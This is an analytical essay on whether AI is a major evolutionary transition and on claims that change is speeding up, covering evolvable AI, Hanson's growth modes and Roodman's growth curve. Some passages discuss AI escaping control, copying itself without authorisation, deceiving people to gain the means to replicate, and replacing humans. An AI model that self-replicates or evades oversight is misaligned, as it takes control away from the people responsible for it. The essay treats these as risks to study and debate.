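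This version avoids the long wait for human generations. It also deals with one of McShea's objections to treating human groups as individuals, that societies seldom produce daughter societies. His objection about boundaries still applies, because employees can change jobs and belong to other groups. They also have their children outside the company. Such a company would reproduce much as a franchise does, but its members would be less tightly bound together than the parts of a cell.

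Rainey warns that people might not control such a union. In the eukaryotic cell, control went to the nucleus, which came from the archaeon, rather than to the mitochondria. Evolutionary theory doesn't imply that the partner that started the process will control the result, so people could end up in the position of mitochondria. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes such a change as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy. But as far as anyone knows, nothing that went through those transitions valued its autonomy, so they offer people little reassurance.

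*Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that selection might act on human–AI pairs through the ideas they spread. Language models can now recombine ideas on a large scale, and the ideas that spread best need not benefit the people who hold them. But ideas pass easily between unrelated people, so their success is a poor reason to call a human–AI pair an individual. The same problem arises for groups whose customs spread to other groups.

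### AI as a separate line of descent

Szathmáry thinks AI could bring about a new major transition without merging with humans. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), he, the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels define *evolvable AI* as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current research and could be a kind of "Life 2.0". In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that they might "replace or at least dominate humans".

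Müller and colleagues contrast two ways AI could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. Developers already do something like this when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, test them and build on the best.

In an *ecosystem* scenario, programs copy themselves in an open environment without anyone setting a goal, and those that copy themselves best become common. A small example is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either. Tierra's programs stay inside the simulation, but Müller and colleagues fear that self-copying AI could evolve in the same way on computers that people rely on.

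Such AI could harm people without being cleverer than them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. Self-copying AI would also use resources that people need. Attempts to destroy it would leave behind the copies that were best at escaping, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

AI might also evolve much faster than living things, because it could pass on what it had learned. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from distant lineages instead of relying on the right mutation to arise. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a suggestion that AI could go further by working out which ability it needed and then finding the code for it.

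*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the difference in speed. In each generation, every individual takes one of two actions. Only one action succeeds, and those who took the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 90 per cent of its members take it. A lineage whose members all took it would die out the first time that action failed.

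Let *p* be the chance that the first action succeeds and *f* the share of a lineage that takes it. The average growth lost in each generation, measured in natural logarithms, is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose the environment has just changed, so that *p* is now 0.9, but nearly everyone still divides evenly between the two actions. The formula gives a loss of about 0.37, so they multiply about 31 per cent less per generation than a lineage with the best division.

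With natural selection alone, a lineage that already has the best division must outgrow the others. It typically needs about 38 generations to equal them in number if it starts as one individual for every million others, and about 75 if it starts as one for every trillion. The wait has no upper limit, because the best lineage can start out arbitrarily rare.

Individuals that learn and pass on what they have learned can adapt without waiting for a rare lineage to spread. Lo and Zhao show that adaptation is faster still when agents also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, if learning is effective enough. But if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, agents that produce more variants just reach that behaviour sooner, and their scores keep improving as they do.

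If a population of AIs displaced people, the change would resemble grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. No separate units would have joined into a larger one, so it would not be a transition in individuality. It could more plausibly count as a change in inheritance, because the programs would form an evolving population that passed on information without genes or human learners.

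Displacing people would not strengthen the case that AI is a major transition, because earlier transitions did not have to eliminate what came before. Bacteria still live alongside eukaryotes, and solitary insects alongside ants. How much AI harmed humanity would therefore be a separate question from whether it was a transition.

### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to evolving on its own. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich had already argued that natural selection in its minimal sense doesn't have to produce selfish creatures. It requires only that individuals vary, that some reproduce more than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Dog breeding meets these conditions, and many breeds are obedient and gentle.

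Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats only partly meet this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI easily meets it, because people, rather than competition in the wild, determine which systems are built, copied and released. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, as some fighting dogs are, but its dangerous traits then come from what its breeders wanted.

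Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution. The system alters the code of AI agents, tests the new versions and keeps promising ones as parents for the next round. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that it still belongs in the breeder scenario, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents become parents.

Müller and colleagues reply that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

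The chess example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But Boudry and Friederich themselves observe that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained, and that developers will probably have strong incentives to build systems that have one. A chess program is a poor guide to systems that can write software and use the internet, because it can't affect whether anyone copies it, however well it plays.

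The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Different users may select versions that hold people's attention, evade filters or help with attacks. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners producing new breeds without a central plan. He is right that people are still doing the selecting. But each of them has less control, since a breeder who refuses to breed from a dangerous animal doesn't stop the neighbours from doing so.

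Boudry repeated his criticism in a letter to the journal in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that deceives people may also gain the means to copy itself. AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues think this copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, but did not result from it.

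They add that society should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, even if it's uncertain when it might occur. This precaution can justify strict rules on self-copying AI, but it isn't evidence that such AI is about to start evolving. Boudry also thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned, so the disagreement is mainly about how close the danger is.

Boudry even finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has lasted decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans don't fit this pattern well, because our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. He answers that those animals had no intelligent help, whereas people would have help from domesticated AI.

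AI may be more likely to remain a partner to humans while it depends on them. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection can favour AI that benefits people while AI depends on them to reproduce. If that dependence continues, the model's human population can decline but never falls to zero. Once AI can sustain its own growth, selection can eliminate the helpful behaviour, and AI could replace people. Restrictions on which systems may be deployed can also influence how AI evolves, but the effect may not last after the restrictions end.

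AI that escaped human control might also start planning its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich think this is plausible for systems that understand their own situation, and they argue that selection would then be no more blind than it is under human breeding. Lo and Zhao call the process *agent-directed evolution*, though in their model natural selection still acts on the results. This would change how new variants arise and who chooses among them, which the three features drawn from the 1995 list do not cover. It could happen without a merger or even a new way of storing information.

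### From farming to AI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argues in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* (2025) that AI is the latest of several recent major transitions. Farming made people, crops and livestock dependent on one another. Cities brought together specialists who could no longer feed themselves. Industry joined people to coal-burning engines, a step he compares to the cell's acquisition of mitochondria. He likens the electrical grid to an early nervous system. AI now adds huge numbers of complex predictors, which he compares to brains.

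His best evidence is how dependent people have become on technology. The Pirahã of the Amazon can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food. Few New Yorkers could do the same. He imagines a nuclear explosion in space that destroys electronic equipment across the United States. The Pirahã would not notice such an event. Americans in 1924 would have coped too, because only half of their households had electricity and most essential machinery was mechanical. Today, he argues, water, food and transport would fail together, causing mass deaths.

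This is a good reason to think that people have become parts of a system they can't easily leave. But the first feature on Agüera y Arcas's list is the loss of independent reproduction. Steam engines could never reproduce independently, and factory workers still have children in their own households. Farming comes closest, because maize can hardly spread its seeds without people, but people can live without maize.

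Without joint reproduction, the remaining features are division of labour and new ways of storing and passing on information, neither of which is rare. Writing, money, printing and the telephone all helped people specialise and share information, yet hardly anyone counts each of them as a major transition.

Agüera y Arcas says that AI is a big deal because "there just haven't been that many" major transitions. If every invention with these features counts, there have been many. If he leaves some out because their consequences were smaller, he has to judge AI's importance before putting it on the list, so its place there can't be evidence that it is important.

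Applying a looser standard to recent events also makes transitions seem to be speeding up. Farming, cities, industry and AI would make four in the past 12,000 years, compared with eight in the 1995 list for the whole history of life. Agüera y Arcas thinks the acceleration is real, because better learners can bring about the next transition sooner. But the earlier part of the list would also be much longer if it included every change that made organisms more dependent on one another.

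AI could be continuous with earlier human history even if cities are not organisms. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions, but not transitions in individuality. On that view, AI could belong with language because it changes how people store and pass on information, whether or not it ever forms a new individual.

*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that groups of people, together with their distinctive cultures, became higher-level individuals more than half a million years ago, and possibly as long as two million years ago. If so, AI would be joining an individual that already existed. However, the evidence that human groups are individuals is weak, for the reasons McShea gave.

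### Which criteria does AI meet?

The strongest case for counting AI as a major transition is that it changes how skills are inherited. A book can describe a skill, but each reader still has to learn it, whereas a copy of a trained AI model has the skill from the start. Ordinary programs have long let people copy skills this way, but only skills that programmers could spell out in instructions. AI extends this to skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as recognising a face.

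This is a new way to pass on abilities, but it may not be a new system of heredity in the sense that DNA is. People still make most of the copies, and the copies don't usually pass on what they learn to descendants of their own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether an AI system can do five things:

- create new copies or instances of itself
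- preserve features such as its memories or code in later versions
- produce variations in those features
- operate where some variants do better than others
- reach outside resources, such as cloud computers.

Together these would show whether the system could become a lineage. Testing a model's intelligence would not show this, because a model could have many descendants or none, however capable it is.

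| Criterion | Does AI meet it now? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI reproduce only as one unit | No | Inheritance that ties the reproduction of people to that of their AI |
| Division of labour | Yes, but many technologies do | People and AI becoming unable to do without each other |
| A new way of passing on information | Partly, because trained abilities can be copied exactly | AI systems routinely passing on what they learn to their own descendants |
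| Variation, inheritance and selection | Yes, mainly under human control | Selection that no longer depends on people's choices |
| A self-sustaining population outside human control | No, although some systems have copied themselves | Copies that survive, vary and multiply in the open |

AI might become a new evolving lineage long before people and AI could merge into a new kind of individual. Programs can pass through many generations in a day, whereas selection on families with inherited AI would take human generations.

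## Is change speeding up towards the present?

Lists of great events usually become crowded near the end. Agüera y Arcas's list, for example, has four transitions since the start of farming. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky writes that the last few million years have been more eventful than the several billion before them, and the last few hundred years more eventful than the several million before those. If he is right, we live in the fastest-changing period in the history of life.

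Some writers use lists of milestones as evidence that change is speeding up. These lists depend on someone's judgement about what to include. Other writers use estimates of how fast populations and economies have grown. The lists give more dramatic results, but the growth estimates are better evidence.

### Milestones on a curve

In 1996, the economist Graeme Snooks compared the intervals between major changes in biological and human history. The physicist Alexander Panov later compiled a list of twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea that change is speeding up famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which used Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet.

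Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. He first turned the intervals into rates, so that a gap of a hundred years became a rate of one-hundredth of a milestone per year. For Modis's list, the best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the calendar year. The interval between milestones is therefore always about half the time left until 2029. In 1829, with 200 years to go, milestones were coming about once a century. Two thousand years before 2029, they were coming about once a millennium, and two billion years ago about once every billion years. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with 1.886 on top and 2027 as the final date.

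At that final date the formula divides by zero and the rate becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. An exponential curve never becomes infinite. Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential, and he did not calculate his date of 2045 from this curve. Panov used a different method on his list and got 2004. Snooks did not calculate a date.

Korotayev was sceptical at first and had many complaints about which events the lists included and how they were dated. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked independently, with no sources in common, yet the formula accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in each list. He thinks the date marks roughly when acceleration gives way to a slowdown, as has already happened with population growth, and he does not expect an explosion of progress.

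In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted nearly the same curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population began to fall behind it in the early 1970s. For 2020, a rounded version of the formula gave about 31 billion people, roughly four times the real number.

### Why a list drawn up in any year ends in a rush

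The main objection to the milestone curves is that people know and care more about the recent past. Someone listing milestones in 2000 would almost certainly include the computer, but someone doing so in the year 5000 might cover the whole twentieth century in one entry. Less evidence also survives from older periods, because rocks erode and documents rot.

Suppose people always choose events so that each is half as old as the one before. The table compares a list made in the year 1000 with one made in 2000.

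| Age of event when the list is made | Gap before the next event | Date, if listed in 1000 | Date, if listed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 years | 800 years | about 600 BC | 400 |
| 800 years | 400 years | 200 | 1200 |
| 400 years | 200 years | 600 | 1600 |
| 200 years | 100 years | 800 | 1800 |
| 100 years | 50 years | 900 | 1900 |
| 50 years | 25 years | 950 | 1950 |

Every gap is half the age of the older event, so the rate is always 2 divided by the age, and it doubles when the age halves. On a graph with two logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the points lie on a straight line. The rate becomes infinite in the year the list is made, so the person writing in 1000 and the person writing in 2000 would each conclude that history was speeding up towards their own year.

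Modis's list closely follows this pattern. The gap after a milestone is typically half the milestone's age, and in every case but the last it is between a third and three-quarters of that age. Modis counted back from 2000, so a perfect halving list would have given 2 / (2000 − *t*). The fitted date is later because the gaps barely shrink at the end. The last three milestones are 100, 50 and 5 years old, so the final two gaps are 50 and 45 years.

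The figure of 99.9 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the ages range from ten billion years to five years. If 27 events fell at random along a logarithmic timeline covering that range, a formula of this kind would still typically account for about 97 per cent of the variation.

Modis's milestones are spaced more evenly than random ones would be, but this depends on how he grouped them. One entry, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the first vertebrates, the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects and reptiles, which appeared over about 200 million years. Listing these events separately would make that distant period look much more eventful. Another entry combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik.

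Modis and Panov used different sources but shared a bias, since both wrote at about the same time and worked backwards from modern civilisation. Both lists start with life in general, then narrow to mammals, apes, and finally humans and their inventions. Modis includes the first orangutan, for example. Events naturally become more recent as the lists narrow to smaller groups that include us.

Korotayev also supports the curve by comparing it with population growth, but the comparison can't show whether Panov chose the right events. Alexey Fomin calculated that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's turning points and the next, and that the intervals shrank by about the same factor. This would make sense if more people produced more inventions. But Panov's intervals shrink in proportion to the time left until 2027, and until the 1970s the population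 grew in inverse proportion to the time left until the same date, so the two factors have to match.

Agüera y Arcas argues in Antikythera that better learners bring on the next transition sooner. This is a good reason to expect some real acceleration, and culture clearly does change faster than genes. But the argument doesn't establish how much of the acceleration in a list of events is real, because bias in choosing the events could produce the same curve by itself.

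*This Can't Go On* (Karnofsky) uses *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* as part of its evidence that change has sped up. The book starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky accepts that such books may favour the recent past, but he still thinks their overall impression is accurate, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on memory

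Old chronologies could help separate real acceleration from bias. If human history really is accelerating, lists written in 1700 or 1850 should point to about the same final date as modern lists. If the apparent acceleration comes from memory, each list should point to a date near the time it was written.

Another approach is to choose a rule for including events before looking at their dates. Okasha's rule for major transitions counts only events in which free-living units combined into a larger one. The latest widely accepted example, the insect colony, is more than 100 million years old, whereas Modis lists twenty milestones since then. By Okasha's rule, major transitions have not sped up recently. But the rule excludes cultural changes, and it yields too few events to fit a curve reliably.

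A better method is to measure the same quantity in every period, which avoids having to choose events. The largest body size, for example, increased mainly in two jumps hundreds of millions of years ago, so it does not show change speeding up towards the present, but human population and economic output do. An estimate of the population in 5000 BC may be badly wrong, but researchers include it whether or not the period seems interesting.

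### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the Great Filter, divides economic history into a few *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits them to estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, over the past two million years. Until a few centuries ago most people lived near subsistence, so early world product can be estimated from population. In a 2000 revision, Hanson's preferred model gives these figures:

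| What was growing | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Foraging economy | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson argues that a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing activity inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy was doubling only about once a century. Most such activities slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very occasionally, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Hanson suggests that this can happen only once an economy is large enough or has the right technology.

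Hanson's model gives industry the oddly late date of 2020 because it allows modes to overlap. Farming replaced foraging quickly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so industry took over gradually, and its contribution did not exceed farming's until 2020.

This part of the model has not held up well. When the two contributions are equal, total growth should be halfway between the old and new rates, so by 2020 the world economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the economy took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds the modes together. It gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard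 to interpret.

The row for brains combines two estimates for the past 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the largest brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the size of the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, or about sixteen times in all. Hanson includes brains because an economy like ours could not arise until an animal had a brain like ours.

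Hanson admits that brain size isn't a form of economic output, so the jump from brains to foraging is between different kinds of quantity. The largest brain size reached so far would also rise in a passive trend, and mammals' relative brain size fell for a time after the large dinosaurs died out. The brain row therefore adds little support to the pattern in the economic rows.

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that the doubling time would shorten by about the same factor as before. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier factors gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In his example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and the economy grows by a larger factor in the next six years than it had in the previous two million.

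The close agreement between the three answers is misleading. They come from only three ratios, one of which involves brains, and they all start from a doubling time of 6.3 years that the world economy has not reached. Hanson's simpler model gives a range from two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had estimated between one month and four years, while a later version of the main paper (Hanson 2000) gives days rather than years.

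The timing is just as uncertain. If the industrial mode had ended after as much economic growth as the foraging or farming mode, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with the brain mode give dates as late as 2120.

Hanson tested the models on growth that had already happened. Using data only up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The economy actually grew 37-fold. But both models were extrapolating a growth mode that had already begun by 1900, which is much easier than predicting one that has not yet begun.

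### Roodman's single curve

Roodman fits one accelerating curve instead of a series of modes. In its basic form,

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ,

where *y* is the size of the world economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on size. If *B* were zero, the economy would grow at a constant rate. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55.

With this value, every doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so each takes about two-thirds as long as the last. If one doubling took 30 years, the next would take about 20 and the one after that about 14. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 95 years.

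The usual explanation for accelerating growth is that more people have more ideas. One farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop others from using it, so an idea is worth more in a larger population. More output then supports more people, who have still more ideas. Roodman adds random shocks to his model, since an epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047.

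Roodman does not think output will become infinite. The result shows that the model leaves out something that would eventually matter, such as the limited supply of energy. In another version of the model, where growth uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The model matches the past reasonably well, with most observations since 10,000 BC falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. But growth was faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower than predicted since 1960. In the basic equation, the time left before the economy becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 19 years grows at about 3.6 per cent a year, which leaves about 50 years, whereas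 Roodman's median date was only 27 years away in 2020.

One reason for the slowdown is that richer people now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to as many extra people with ideas. Karnofsky thinks that AI able to do research could restart the cycle.

When Roodman starts the model a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BC, it gives humanity's ancestors a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off. He suggests that this could be an observation selection effect, because only a species that did take off could calculate the odds. The model may also describe life before language poorly. He thinks the model is certainly incomplete, and prefers the version that starts later.

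### Can the data tell steps from a curve?

Hanson compared his growth modes with a smooth curve that becomes infinite. The curve became infinite in 2004 and missed the data by 10 per cent on average, compared with 1.8 per cent for the simpler set of modes. But a model with four modes has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each mode, while a simple curve has only two or three. A model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is no closer to the truth. Roodman's model also includes random shocks that let the economy stray from the curve, which Hanson's comparison did not allow.

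The early data are too poor to settle the question. One set of population estimates that Roodman cites has an uncertainty of 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 25 per cent for 1700. At Hanson's growth rate for the farming era, a 100 per cent error equals nine centuries of growth. Errors of that size could make steady growth look like acceleration, or hide real acceleration.

There is even less evidence for the foraging mode. Hanson uses one estimate of 10,000 people two million years ago and another of half a million in 750,000 BC. Steady growth between the two would double the population about every 220,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time in the model.

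Roodman tested whether such errors would change his forecast. When he lowered all the estimates, changing the oldest most, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043. The forecast is not very sensitive to errors that all run in the same direction. But choosing between steps and a smooth curve requires knowing how growth changed from one century to the next, and the errors for different centuries may run in different directions.

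The evidence is better for recent centuries. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, rises by a steady amount each year rather than by a steady percentage, as economists usually assume. If it rises from 100 to 102 and then to 104, for example, the percentage increase slowly falls. The yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by steady amounts.

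These results favour occasional steps over a smooth curve, and they count against the idea that technology has been accelerating continuously up to the present. They don't confirm Hanson's modes, because productivity leaves out growth in the number of workers and machines, and because Philippon finds three steps over three centuries in which Hanson's preferred model has a single slow transition.

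Hanson's and Roodman's accounts are also more similar than they appear. Roodman points out that if each growth mode led to a much faster one, an endless series of them would also take the economy to infinity in a finite time. Both agree that the world economy took centuries or longer to double for most of human history and now takes a couple of decades. That difference is far too large to be explained by errors in the early data, so the acceleration is real, though its shape and future are uncertain.

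### Growth that cannot last

Karnofsky calculates how long the present rate of growth could continue. At 2 per cent a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as large as today's whole world economy. Spreading to other galaxies wouldn't help in time, because even light would take far longer than 8,200 years to get out of ours and reach them.

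An economy can grow without using more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Economic value isn't a physical quantity, so atoms set no strict limit on it. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers readers who object that creativity could go on improving life indefinitely. But if the number of people stayed the same, each person would need to be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times better off than people are today, and it is hard to imagine what that could mean for anything like a human being.

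Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* estimates that if energy use kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, humanity would need all the energy from every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. If this growth all took place on Earth, waste heat would boil water at the surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source. The economy could keep growing for longer only by using less and less energy per unit of output.

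Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit on atoms in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20. Growth could also slow to a stop, or a catastrophe could end it. Karnofsky infers that this century will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, because growth at 2 per cent a year could last only about 82 centuries. A history with repeated collapses and recoveries could contain more centuries of such fast growth.

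Fast growth therefore lasts only a short time, whether stagnation, an explosion or a collapse follows. If the history of life were a marathon, industry would have lasted less than three millimetres so far, and another 8,200 years of growth at 2 per cent would add about eight centimetres. By the shortest current estimate, plants will survive for another nine kilometres.

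## Would the arrival of artificial intelligence matter more than earlier changes?

A brief event can have long consequences. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs did most of its damage within a few years, and its effects have lasted 66 million years. Several writers expect AI to produce a short burst of growth, which could matter just as much. They consider its arrival as important as the origin of humans, or as photosynthesis. These claims are about the size of the change, so they could be true even if nobody can affect how it turns out.

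### From the last invention to the Novacene

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument explains how improvement could sustain itself but not how far it would go, since each new machine might be only slightly better than the last and much harder to design.

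In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Other animals adapt mainly through natural selection, in which the unsuccessful die. People can simulate actions in their heads, so they can learn that walking on thin ice is dangerous without trying it. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, and that machines would run such simulations much faster still. He quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

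In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sorts life by what it can redesign. He calls bacteria Life 1.0 because only evolution can change their bodies or behaviour. People are Life 2.0. We can learn Portuguese or surgery, which Tegmark compares to installing software, but we can't give ourselves larger brains. Life 3.0 would redesign both its body and its mind. On this scheme, the arrival of AI could be the start of just the third stage in life's four-billion-year history. But redesign is the scheme's only criterion, so the rise of oxygen and the first nucleated cells both fall within the first stage.

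James Lovelock, who made the early estimate of how long the biosphere would last, called the coming age the "Novacene". Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book *Novacene*, describes electronic beings that design and build themselves and become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than people. Lovelock thought they would see us much as we see plants. He compared humans to the first photosynthesising organisms, which prepared the way for a later stage of evolution. He also thought electronic life could never arise directly from a planet's chemistry, so organic life always had to come first.

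Lovelock expected organic and electronic life to get along, because electronic beings would need plants and microbes to keep the Earth cool. That would give them a reason to preserve a biosphere, but not necessarily people, and he allowed that they might need it only at first.

Two other writers extend the claim to the whole universe. Steven Dick, an astronomer and historian of science, argued in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003) that most alien civilisations, if any exist, would be much older than ours and would have had time to replace biological brains with machines. The astronomer Martin Rees has similarly argued that if machines replace a species within a few thousand years of its inventing technology, and then last for billions of years, they will account for most of the history of intelligence.

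The argument holds even if very few technological species leave lasting machines. Suppose each species lasts 10,000 years, and only one in a thousand leaves machines that last a billion years. Machine intelligence would still exist for about a hundred times as long in total. But the billion years is a guess, and nobody has observed any such machines. Lovelock took this as evidence that none exist yet, since he thought astronomers would easily notice them. He and Rees could both be right if machines come to dominate the history of intelligence but have not yet begun to do so.

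### Comparing AI with older events

These writers point to different features of AI: what it is made of, its ability to redesign itself, its speed, its prospects beyond Earth and how hard it would be to undo. An event can have one of these features without the others.

Any ranking also needs a rule for which effects to credit to each event. AI depends on people, people are animals, and animals depend on the nucleated cell. If each event gets credit for everything it made possible, AI can never outrank the nucleated cell, because every effect of AI is also an effect of that cell. The origin of life would then rank first. The table avoids this by comparing what each event changed directly.

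| Event | New material for minds? | Did it change how improvement happens? | Time to take hold | Reach | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of oxygen | No | No | About 200 million years | Whole planet | Over 2 billion years |
| Nucleated cell | No | Yes, if sex began with it | Perhaps a billion years | Whole planet | About 1.8 billion years |
| Animals | Yes, nerve cells | A little, through learning | At least 50 million years | Sea, then land | 600–800 million years |
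| Language | No | Yes, because skills accumulate | Unknown | Nearly all land | At least tens of thousands of years |
| Industry | No | Partly, through organised research | Under 300 years | Whole planet and brief trips beyond | Under 300 years |
| AI | Yes, computer chips | Partly, so far | Decades, if it does | Computers on Earth, perhaps other stars later | Too early to tell |

AI is most clearly new in its material, since every other mind we know of consists of living cells. Agüera y Arcas, who places AI in a series with farming and cities, thinks this difference matters less than it seems. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he argues that brains literally are computers and that life has been computational from the start. In an experiment at Google, random strings of code interacted using only eight basic instructions, and after a few million interactions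 some had become programs that copied themselves. The experiment shows that self-copying can arise without a designer, but not that animals are programs.

The use of silicon is a weak reason to expect a large change from AI unless it brings one of the other features with it. An AI that thought no better or faster than a person, and cost as much to copy as a person costs to raise, would change very little.

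*Speed* is one such feature. Lovelock says that an early single cell took about a second to respond to a change in light, whereas an electronic being might detect one in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. He calls this a million million times faster, but by his figures it is a thousand million million times faster. Fast sensing doesn't imply fast thinking, however, and fast thinking has its own limits. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

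A change can also happen quickly without having large effects. If AI transforms the world within decades, it will have done so much faster than oxygen or animals did, though the asteroid was faster still. Speed makes a change more dangerous because living things have less time to adapt, but the slow rise of oxygen altered the planet more deeply than most sudden disasters.

AI could most clearly surpass every earlier change in its *spread beyond Earth*. No earlier event carried life to another star, or even to another planet unless microbes travelled inside meteorites. Machines need no air or food, and one could stay switched off for a journey of ten thousand years. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and if AI spread through even a small part of it, the change would cover far more territory than oxygen did. This feature also has the least evidence behind it. People have sent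 machines out of the solar system, but none that can repair itself indefinitely or build another.

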